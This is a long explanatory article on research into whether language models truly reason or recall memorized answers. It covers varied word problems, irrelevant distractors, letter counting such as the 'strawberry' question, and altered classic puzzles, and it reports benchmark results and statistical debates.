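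GPT-4 later solved 15 of the problems that Marcus had used to show GPT-3's errors. Smith wrote in *The LLM Deep Fake* (Mind Matters, 2023) that language models had become "far more impressive" within a year. By late 2026, three years before its deadline, Alexander's forecast had nearly come true. The best models now correctly answer nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions, though not every time.

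Marcus correctly predicted that people would keep finding new failures. He allowed that making GPT-4 fail might take three paragraphs instead of one. Tang's BrainBench questions are much shorter than three paragraphs, and GPT-5.4 still missed more than a quarter of them. Because these are trick questions, the result shows that failures are still easy to find but doesn't show that they are common.

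The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. Models got bigger, but developers also trained the newer ones to reason in steps, so size alone doesn't explain it. Alexander and Marcus also disagreed less about this than their exchange suggests. Alexander gave only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive without a further paradigm shift. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, put the chance that a shift was needed at 90% and accepted a bet on it. The bet is still open, and people could reasonably disagree about whether reasoning models already count as a paradigm shift.

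## Word problems with changed names, numbers and details

The 50 bat-and-ball sums that Hagendorff and colleagues prepared were variants of one problem. A variant is a question made by changing another question's wording, names, numbers or conditions. Researchers can produce many variants from a template, which is a problem with blanks in place of its names and numbers. They specify which values each blank can take and how to work out the answer from them, and a program fills in the blanks.

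If the values stay within a narrow range, every version is about equally hard, and a model that knows how to solve one should solve them all. The average score can't show whether it does. A model that averages 50% may get each version right half the time, or it may always solve the same half of the versions and fail the rest. In the second case, its success depends on numbers that shouldn't matter. Researchers therefore also look at how much scores vary across versions. But some variation arises by chance, and critics of these tests have argued that researchers read too much into it.

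### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

In the "Alice in Wonderland" problem, Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the question is how many sisters each of her brothers has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is their sister too. If she has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven. The problem doesn't state that Alice counts, so the solver has to infer it.

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues gave models four versions of this problem, using only numbers up to seven. They ran each version at least 30 times with each of several prompts, some with instructions to think carefully. The work first appeared in 2024, with the phrase "complete reasoning breakdown" in its title.

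In the main comparison, which excluded reasoning models, GPT-4o did best with an average of 58.9%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 50.7% and GPT-4 with 48.0%. All the others scored below 40%, and some, including Command R+ and Qwen1.5-72B, never answered correctly.

GPT-4's scores on individual versions varied widely around its average. In 60 tries at each, it got one version right almost every time and another wrong almost every time. This spread was not due to chance, because a model with a 50% chance of success on every version would almost always have scored between about 35% and 65% on each. Taking the most common of several answers wouldn't help, because on the versions a model usually failed, its most common answer was wrong.

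The researchers then tested whether the models lacked a simpler skill. They kept the description of the family and changed only the final question, asking how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that had scored close to zero on the original question did well on all three. The question about girls is the most informative because, like the original, it requires counting Alice and its answer is *M* + 1. So the models could count Alice as a girl, but usually failed to count her as her brother's sister.

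The latest version of the paper adds reasoning models. Nezhurina and colleagues worried that the original problem had entered training data by then, so they used three newer ones, about friends, a larger family and circles of colleagues. The largest ordinary models averaged well below 20% on these, while most reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters averaged between 30% and 60%. DeepSeek-R1 did much better than DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model that DeepSeek built it from, so post-training probably caused the improvement. This looks more like a general improvement than a fix for one problem, because s1.1-32B, one of the better models, got 69.8% on the friends problem after fine-tuning on only a small set of worked reasoning unrelated to Alice.

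However, most reasoning models' scores still varied widely between versions of the same problem. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports the same pattern for models trained to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones. One such model, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B, scored 94.3% on MATH-500, a test of advanced math, and 0.3% on the friends problem. A score that low suggests the model misunderstood the question in much the same way each time.

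OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were the exceptions: they averaged above 70%, and their scores differed only slightly between versions. Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out contamination for these two. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from it whether the leading models of late 2026 still have this problem.

### GSM-Symbolic

Four versions of one problem are a narrow test. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) applied the method to GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They then tested 25 models on the resulting 50 test sets, each containing one version of each question.

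Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, usually by a few points. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o hardly changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Scores also varied across the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitated solutions from their training data.

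Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov questioned the statistics in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). They pointed out that chance alone produces this much spread. If a model has the same probability *p* of getting each question right, its score on a set of 100 questions has a standard deviation of

√(100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)).

For Gemma 2 9B, with *p* = 0.791, that comes to 4.1 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a standard deviation of only 3.0. The observed spread was probably smaller because some templates were easy for the model in every version and others were always too hard.

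In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that this calculation assumes away the problem, because a student who understands a question will solve it whatever the characters are called, rather than have a 79% chance of solving it. This standard is reasonable, but testing it requires comparing versions of the same problem, which a total score on 100 different problems doesn't do. Mirzadeh and colleagues made this comparison for Gemma 2 9B, changing only the names, and found that it sometimes failed new versions of questions it had answered correctly.

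The drop in average scores is also less certain than it first seemed. Ivanova and colleagues found a statistically significant drop in only three of the 25 models, and a significant improvement in a fourth. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran the test on 20 of the open models and found a significant change in eight (*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, 2026).

Part of the drop may come from harder arithmetic. One original question is about 62 toys, but its template only allows totals from 100 to 500. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers overall, and when they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For Gemma 2 9B, though, arithmetic explains little of the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of the equations it wrote were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Over a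 four-step solution, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, but the model's accuracy fell by eight.

### GSM1k

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI had people write entirely new problems without help from AI. To match GSM8K's difficulty, they asked for the same mix of short and long solutions, then discarded problems until the answers were also about the same size as GSM8K's. The remaining 1,205 problems make up GSM1k.

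Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, a new set meant to match GSM8K, picked out the new problem 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Other annotators had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, and solved an average of 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. So the new problems were no harder, and perhaps slightly easier.

Some models, notably in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models scored about the same on both. The drop tended to be larger in models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K, which suggests that their training data included some of its problems. But memorization explained only a small part of the scores. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of the new problems.

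Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had kept test questions out of the training data for that model alone. They concluded that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if its training data included test questions.

The researchers kept the GSM1k questions private so that no model could train on them. They promised to publish the questions by June 2025, because they expected grade-school math to be too easy for new models by then.

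### Adding an irrelevant detail

Mirzadeh and colleagues also built GSM-NoOp, in which each question contains an extra detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

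For comparison, the researchers made some templates harder by adding conditions that do affect the answer. A question about the price of a phone call, for instance, gained a second price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two relevant conditions added | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
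| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Ivanova and colleagues found the drops in the last column statistically significant for all 25 models. The length of the questions doesn't explain the drops, since o1-preview did well on questions with two extra conditions that affected the answer. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the extra detail hardly helped in some cases, though a few of the weaker models improved a lot.

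### Are the details really irrelevant?

The LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that people usually mention things for a reason, so someone who mentions small kiwis may want them left out of the count. The post also reports a new test of this argument, and Benjamin Sturgeon published the test's data on Hugging Face.

Apple never released GSM-NoOp, so the test needed new questions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an extra detail for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, following three examples from the original paper, and 945 of the results were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged the added detail irrelevant in only 117 of those. It accepted, for example, a discount for orders of 50 or more in a question about a smaller order, but rejected a remark that three of a basketball player's three-point baskets were actually worth two points, which could change the answer.

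GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 took the test in March 2026. On the 117 questions that passed, their scores were only 0 to 2 points lower with the extra detail, a difference within the range of chance. On the full set, their scores dropped by almost the same amount as in the 2024 paper.

The result is good evidence that a score on such a test depends heavily on which details its builder accepts as irrelevant. Some of the wrong answers in 2024 may have been reasonable responses to unclear questions. GPT-4o lost 32 points in the original study and almost none on these 117 questions, so the difference probably comes from the questions and isn't evidence that newer models have improved.

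The filter is also open to doubt because a language model, GPT-5.5, did the filtering. It was likely to reject as ambiguous any detail that tends to mislead language models, even if people would have ignored it. For example, it rejected the detail that the items had been on sale for €12 the month before, though most people would probably just use the current price. Claude Opus also judged the details and was less strict, accepting 36% of them compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. The drops were still too small to distinguish from zero, which makes the result somewhat more convincing.

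Neither the original paper nor the reply gives a human baseline, which is the score of people who take the same test under stated conditions. Having one would help greatly to settle this question.

Ambiguous wording doesn't explain all the errors. In another GSM-NoOp question, Liam buys school supplies at listed prices, which were 10% lower last year, and the task is to work out how much he should pay "now". Last year's prices are therefore irrelevant, and the answer is $291. The o1-preview model took 10% off and answered $261.90.

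### Distracting details and longer reasoning

The counting questions in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) are much less ambiguous, and the answer is always two. A typical question starts with the statement that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five distractors, such as statements about probabilities or pieces of Python code, and then asks how many fruits you have.

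The researchers used two methods to test whether more reasoning helps. They asked models to reason for a shorter or longer time. They also let models decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, and compared the short answers with the long ones.

With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time when it reasoned little, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer, whether or not the researchers set the amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 did far worse with five distractors, getting 70% of its shortest answers right and 30% of its longest. But its accuracy didn't fall this way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, so it may have written more because it was already failing to solve the problem. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, perhaps partly because it wrote less.

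Gema and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and found that they often tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. Some considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors. This is the same mistake as subtracting the small kiwis, but here nobody could reasonably think the extra material mattered.

Longer reasoning did not hurt performance on GSM8K itself or on GSM-IC, an older set of word problems with irrelevant sentences added, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the problem.

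*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the comparison of short and long answers on four other benchmarks. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on two and less accurate on the other two. With distractors, longer answers were less accurate on all four, for every model tested. As with DeepSeek-R1, this doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors. Reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones on the Alice problems, but these results suggest that working through everything can lead to more errors when some of the information is useless.

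### Models trained on the template

Changing the numbers in a template is a good way to detect a model that has only memorized a published question and its answer. It works less well on a model trained on the template itself, because the training data already included questions that differ only in their numbers.

Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that their Alice problem had got into Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data. They published the problem in May 2024, and Anthropic released the model in June. It solved all four versions almost every time and did as well when Bob replaced Alice. But its accuracy dropped sharply on a closely related problem that features both Alice and Bob, which the researchers hadn't published before the model's release. However, a month is a short time for a published problem to get into training data, and the new problem may have been a little harder.

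To see whether training could produce this pattern, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on questions generated from the Alice template, mixed with ordinary instructions. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100% on most versions of the original problem, and it also did well when Bob replaced Alice. It still did badly on the problem with both Alice and Bob. The training also removed most of the spread in accuracy between versions of the original problem, so a tester who used only that template would have wrongly concluded that the model could reason about families. The experiment shows that such training would explain the results, but not that Anthropic trained Claude on the problem.

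Mirzadeh and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 word problems with one added condition. The model got slightly better at new problems of that kind but worse at problems with two added conditions.

A tester therefore needs new templates as well as new numbers. GSM1k meets this need because people wrote every problem from scratch. Zhang and colleagues note that templates cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes how to generate variants that also change a problem's meaning. In its worked example, models failed more often on these variants than on versions that changed only the wording, names or numbers, but a single example is weak evidence.

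To catch a model that applies a learned solution without checking whether it fits, even a large collection of templates needs some versions in which changed conditions make the familiar solution give the wrong answer.

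## Counting the letters in a word

Spelling questions are even easier to vary than word problems, because a tester only has to change the word. The best-known example is "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" The answer is three, but in 2024 most chatbots answered two.

Miscounting the letters in a word fits the definition of a common-sense reasoning error, but the cause has little to do with everyday reasoning. The model doesn't receive the letters it has to count, so the error is closer to misreading an image. Letter counting still matters here because it is the best documented example of a targeted fix. Anthropic published the instructions it used, with dates, and researchers have trained a model to count one letter and measured how well it then counted others.

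### Why models miscount

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each token with a number. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The three numbers don't contain the spelling, so the model has to have learned from other text that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out that if the model has learned the wrong count for one token, its total will be wrong even if it adds correctly.

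How a word is split into tokens also depends on capital letters, spaces and punctuation. Rabe and colleagues list 16 ways "strawberry" can appear in a text, which together use 22 different tokens. Developers accept this because tokens save computation. In an example from *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025), a model needs 6 predictions to write a short answer in tokens and would need 25 to write it letter by letter.

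Rabe and colleagues tested whether models miscount letters because tokens hide the spelling of words. They trained pairs of small models on the same text in the same order, and gave one model in each pair the spelling of every token along with the token itself. In the largest pair, the spellings raised letter-counting accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4%. So hidden spelling causes some of the errors, but the model given the spellings still got most questions wrong.

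*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) argues that models struggle mainly with the counting. They made most of their errors on letters that occur more than once in a word, and the frequency of the word or its tokens made no difference. One possible reason is that models tend to answer zero or one, since most letters occur once or not at all in a given word. But the paper allows that a model may not know that "berry" has two r's. A model that knew only that "str" and "berry" each contain an r would answer two for "strawberry", so the same pattern of errors could come from not knowing how many times a letter occurs in a token.

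Some models may have the right count but fail to use it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models' early layers encode the number of letters in a word and their last layers suppress it. Similarly, Li, Krishnan and Padman found that models can register a hidden constraint but fail to apply it in their answers.

### From "strawberry" to "cranberry"

On June 19, 2024, in the OpenAI forum thread *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, w_c_online wrote that adding one line to the prompt fixed the error. By late August, asking how many r's are in "strawberry" was a popular joke. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* quotes an exchange in which a user spells the word out and counts three r's, and ChatGPT replies that there are "still just two".

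*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes two ways to get the right answer from models of the time. GPT-4o gave it if the user first asked for a list of the letters in order. This works because the list puts each letter in the model's context, usually as a separate token. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, code-named "Strawberry" and released in September 2024, answered three without being asked to list the letters first, but took about 22 seconds.

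By then the question was so well known that a correct answer was weak evidence that a model could count letters in other words. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, the sociologist Kieran Healy asked it about "blueberry", and it kept answering that the word has three b's instead of two. Sherwood News reported his post along with another user's test, in which GPT-5 included Indiana and Illinois in a list of states with an R in their names. "Strawberry" does have three r's, so GPT-5 may have reused a learned answer for "blueberry", but one word isn't enough to tell.

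Even "strawberry" wasn't reliably fixed. *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* (Gülen, 2025) reported in December that ChatGPT answered two for both "strawberry" and "raspberry", which each have three. On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that it could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users then asked about "cranberry", which also has three. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered three for "strawberry" but two for "cranberry". 9to5Google reported that ChatGPT repeatedly answered one for "cranberry".

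Both outlets raised the possibility that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer, so that the software recognizes the question and returns a stored reply. Neither had evidence of this, and training on the famous question could have had the same effect. Whatever OpenAI did seems to have been narrow. The model miscounted the r's in "cranberry", which also has three, so it had not even learned to answer "three" for every word ending in "berry". These reports cover only a few tries, and people post failures more readily than successes, so they show that the error still happened in 2026 but not how often.

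### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Anthropic tried a different fix. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a page with dated copies of the instructions that Claude receives on its website and in its apps, shows that the company added two relevant ones on October 22, 2024, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

- When a user asks for a count of a few words or letters, Claude should write a number after each item as it counts. For a long text, it should warn that it can only approximate without doing this.
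- When a user presents a familiar puzzle, Claude should write out the conditions stated in the message and quote the words that support each one. The prompt explains that Claude can "accidentally overlook minor changes to well-known puzzles".

Neither instruction is in the versions of July 12 or September 9, 2024. In those versions, Anthropic already told Claude to think step by step about math and logic problems, but apparently found that this general advice wasn't enough for counting. Both instructions were still there on November 22. Anthropic made them stricter in the prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dated February 24, 2025, which required Claude to finish numbering the letters before it answered and to quote every condition of a classic puzzle word for word. The prompt for Claude Sonnet 4, dated May 22, 2025, contains neither instruction.

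An O'Reilly guide to Claude's prompt treats the counting instruction as a hotfix, a quick repair for a known and embarrassing error. Anthropic doesn't explain on the page why it dropped the instruction. The most likely reason is that it had trained the newer model to count this way without being told.

The counting instruction was better than a stored answer because it gave Claude a method it could use on any word. Writing out the letters makes them visible, and numbering them removes the need to add them up. But like any system prompt, the instruction left the model unchanged, and it didn't apply when developers used Claude through the API. It also depended on Claude recognizing that it had to count. A request for all the states with an R in their names requires the same attention to letters but doesn't mention counting. Even spelling out a word doesn't guarantee a correct count. *Counting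 Ability of Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 still made errors on words of 3 to 10 letters when it reasoned in steps.

The puzzle instruction can draw attention to an altered condition if the user stated it. But it can't supply a hidden constraint, such as the need to have the car at the car wash, because the message contains no words about it to quote.

Comparing Claude's answers before and after October 22 can't show how much these instructions helped, because Anthropic also released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that month.

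### Training a model to count one letter

Conde and colleagues measured the effect of a fix more carefully. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on several thousand English words, each labeled with the number of r's it contains, and then tested it on 7,790 other words. They also asked it to count a's and m's, which it hadn't been trained to do. They repeated the experiment with one version trained on a's and another on m's. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

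| Model | Counting r's | Counting a's | Counting m's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on r's | 0.74% | 12.62% | 1.60% |
| Trained on a's | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on m's | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Training the model to count r's removed 95% of its errors with r's, 86% of those with m's and only 3% of those with a's. The improvement therefore carried over to other letters only in part, whereas a person who had learned to count r's could count m's and a's too. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains. That would explain its near-perfect score on new words, which consist largely of the same tokens, but not why it also got better at counting m's. They take the improvement with m's as a sign that the model had partly learned to count letters in general. They have no explanation for why it barely improved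 with a's.

GPT-4o probably did worse on words like "strawberry" than the 15% error rate suggests, because many English words contain no r or only one, and models make most of their mistakes on repeated letters.

### Does o1 still favor likely answers?

A model that spells a word out can still make mistakes if it drifts toward text that is more common than the text it was given. In 2023, McCoy and others found that language models did better at simple text manipulation when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of these tests on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

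One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, so a program that followed it would do equally well on all of them. But o1-preview decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answers were the most likely text, and only 47% when they were the least likely. In the three other tasks, which included reversing a list of words, its accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was. It tended to write more reasoning when the answer was unlikely, which suggests those cases were harder for it.

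The researchers also compared common tasks with rare versions of them. Earlier models were much better at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters. o1-preview did almost equally well on both, scoring 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. But a gap between common and rare versions appeared when the researchers made other tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was clearly better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

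Nobody seems to have repeated the whole study on newer models. The closest later evidence is an example in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 decoded a shift cipher correctly, but only after repeatedly flagging its answer as doubtful because it "does not make sense in English". It failed to encode a text with the same kind of cipher, although its intermediate steps were correct. McCoy and colleagues would predict this kind of behavior, but it is only one example from early 2025.

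### Testing on words the model hasn't seen

There is little systematic evidence on how well the leading models of 2026 count letters in unfamiliar words. Rabe and colleagues say that recent models still make mistakes when the strawberry question is changed slightly. In their examples from November 2025, which include a made-up word, ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini all made mistakes. These are a few chosen examples, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

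Leading models can count far enough to count the letters in most words. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and lengthened the rows until the models usually miscounted. The median limit was 50 items. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the highest limit was 627. Changing the symbol between items cut one model's limit from 89 to 19, which is still more than the number of letters in most words. So when a leading model miscounts the letters in "cranberry", the word's length is probably not the cause.

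Reasoning did not change the median limit in Dai and Fan's test. They explain that a model can't keep its place among identical items, because a note such as "20 so far" could refer to any of them. The letters of a word are easier to track, since most differ from their neighbors, and Anthropic's numbering method labels even the repeated ones.

To test whether a model counts letters or recalls memorized answers, a tester can start with random dictionary words. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) drew 500 and asked how many times a given letter occurs in each. A model that has only memorized the answer for "strawberry" will do no better on these words than it did before memorizing it, whereas a model that can count letters will do about equally well on famous and obscure words of similar length. The sample should include many words with repeated letters, such as the three g's in "luggage", or a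 model could score well by answering only zero or one. It should also cover several letters, because the version of GPT-4o that Conde and colleagues trained on r's would appear to have no counting problem in a test that used only r's.

Made-up strings guard better against memorized answers, because no web page can contain the answer, but they aren't necessarily harder. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) compared English words with random strings of the same length on eight open models. Of the 25 clear differences it found across its tasks, 23 showed the random strings to be easier. This is probably because tokenizers have few ready-made tokens for random strings and split them into smaller pieces, which hides less of the spelling. The random strings averaged 1.9 letters per token, compared with 3.2 for English words. When the models had to count all the letters in an English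 word without reasoning first, their accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Words with more tokens are also longer, which probably accounts for part of that drop.

A good score on random strings could therefore hide a weakness on real words. A fair comparison needs made-up strings with the same length and number of tokens as the words, such as pieces of real words joined together. If a model still does worse on the made-up strings, it may have relied on remembered answers for the real words, or it may have drifted toward more likely text, as o1-preview did. Its written steps can help distinguish the two, because drifting would show up as a misspelled string.

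The simplest check is to change the spelling of "strawberry". "Strawbery" has two r's, and "strawberrry" has four. A model that answers three for both is probably repeating the answer it learned for the correct spelling. The question should ask the model to count the letters exactly as written, since it might otherwise assume a typing error and count the r's in "strawberry". The tester should also use the developer interface, with no system prompt and no tools, because a chatbot with tools can run a short program instead of counting the letters itself.

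## Classic puzzles with altered conditions

Misspelling "strawberry" in the letter-counting question makes the well-known answer wrong. Testers alter riddles and logic puzzles in the same way, changing a condition in a famous puzzle so that the answer becomes obvious or at least different, and then checking whether the model still gives the famous answer. The famous solution no longer applies after such a change, whereas new names and numbers in a word-problem template mostly leave the method of solution unchanged.

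The surgeon riddle is probably the best-known example. In the original, a father and son are in a car accident and the father dies. At the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The riddle asks how this is possible, and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside removed the puzzle by cutting the accident and giving the surgeon's line to "the emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father".

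In a chat shared on Mistral AI's website, the model still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Ludditus' *claudes dirty secrets* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 said the boy must have two fathers, which accepts the new condition but adds an unnecessary twist. Ethan Mollick used another version in *On Jagged AGI* (2025), where the surgeon says "I can operate on this boy!" OpenAI's o3 insisted that the surgeon was the mother.

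Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, altered a river-crossing puzzle. Four people who weigh 90, 80, 60 and 40 kg want to cross with 20 kg of supplies. In the original, the boat carries only 100 kg, so they need several trips. In the altered version it carries 300 kg, so the full load of 290 kg fits in one trip. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights correctly and noted that the total was within the limit. It then wrote that "they can't all go at once because the boat can only carry 300kg" and planned five crossings, two of them return trips.

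The GitHub user cpldcpu (2024) collects puzzles like these in *Misguided Attention*. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead, and pulling the lever would send it toward a living person. Another asks for four liters from a 6-liter and a 12-liter jug, which is impossible because the jugs can only measure multiples of six. A third alters the widget question from the cognitive reflection test. If 50 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, 100 machines need 50 minutes to make 100 widgets, not 5 minutes as in the original. The collection's notes on how models did are informal, so it is more useful as a source of questions than as a measurement of performance.

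*Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (Williams and Huckle, 2024), which Malek and colleagues also mention, presents 30 easy questions that models fail, 12 of them logic puzzles. Because the set is small and made up of questions that models fail, it can show that an error exists but not how common it is.

### Unpuzzles and RoR-Bench

Two larger sets from 2025 pair each altered puzzle with its original. Malek and colleagues edited 97 well-known puzzles by hand to make the answers obvious, and call the results "unpuzzles". Four people graded the models' answers.

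*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, a Chinese set of 158 pairs of written problems and 57 pairs of image problems. Most come from brain-teaser collections and children's puzzle books. In one pair, the original problem asks when two cars will meet if they start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 got the altered version wrong in both English and Chinese.

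The table shows four models that took both tests. The RoR-Bench scores are for the written problems.

| Model | Famous puzzles (Malek and colleagues) | Unpuzzles | RoR-Bench originals | RoR-Bench altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 72.9% | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 77.3% | 48.5% | 77.3% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 86.5% | 22.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 86.1% | 29.9% |

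The models did about equally well on the two sets of originals, but three of the four did much worse on RoR-Bench's altered problems than on the unpuzzles. Part of the reason is that 32 of the altered RoR-Bench problems have no solution, and o1 recognized this only 14% of the time. Even without those 32, though, o1's score would be only about 34%. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on who altered the puzzles and how.

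Scores on the altered puzzles, or "unpuzzles", also depend on which puzzles the researchers kept. Malek and colleagues told their puzzle editors to check that large models still gave the original solution or answer, and to try another edit if they didn't. The scores are therefore lower than they would be for altered puzzles in general. This selection may also exaggerate progress, because it lowers the scores of the models the editors used but not those of models released later. The newest model in the study, o3, did best on the unpuzzles, scoring 74.2%, compared with 87.6% on the originals.

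Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the unpuzzles to new settings to test whether the famous wording caused the errors. One famous puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color, and the question is whether they can all end up the same color. They can't, but the unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. The version in a new setting replaces the chameleons with soccer fans who switch teams.

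All nine models in this comparison did better in the new settings. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, o1's from 50% to 59% and o3's from 75% to 80%. Malek and colleagues conclude that memorized puzzles caused many of the failures. However, their method favored this result, because they selected unpuzzles that models failed but kept a rewritten version only if the model that wrote it could solve it.

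The models' written solutions are better evidence. Graders found assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and in 38 of o1's. One unpuzzle has two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, so there are five ducks. o1 answered three, as in the original, and explained that "the chicken" was a duck nicknamed Chicken. The error probably came from the original puzzle.

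### Could the model be correcting a misprint?

People mistype, and a helpful assistant often answers the question the user probably meant. On this view, the famous answer is a sensible guess. One reader of Mollick's post commented on his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that they had also taken "can operate" for a typo at first.

Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal wording. On average, this raised scores on the altered problems by only about five points. The increase was larger for o1, from 29.9% to 41.0%. The models may therefore have made some of the errors by correcting supposed misprints, but probably not most of them.

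The instruction also made some models worse at the original problems. Gemini 2.0 Pro fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of fairness and didn't give a definite answer. A model can thus do better on altered puzzles because it has become too strict about wording in general, and a tester who used only altered puzzles would wrongly conclude that its reasoning had been fixed.

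Other kinds of help had limited effects too. When Yan and colleagues showed o1 five other altered problems with their solutions, it scored 43.9%. It scored 49.4% when they gave it the original problem and its solution, plus the instruction to read literally. Ludditus reports a test in which someone gave Claude Sonnet 4 a system prompt with a hint about classic puzzles, much like the instruction Anthropic had used for earlier models. Claude still needed several more prompts before it interpreted the altered surgeon riddle correctly.

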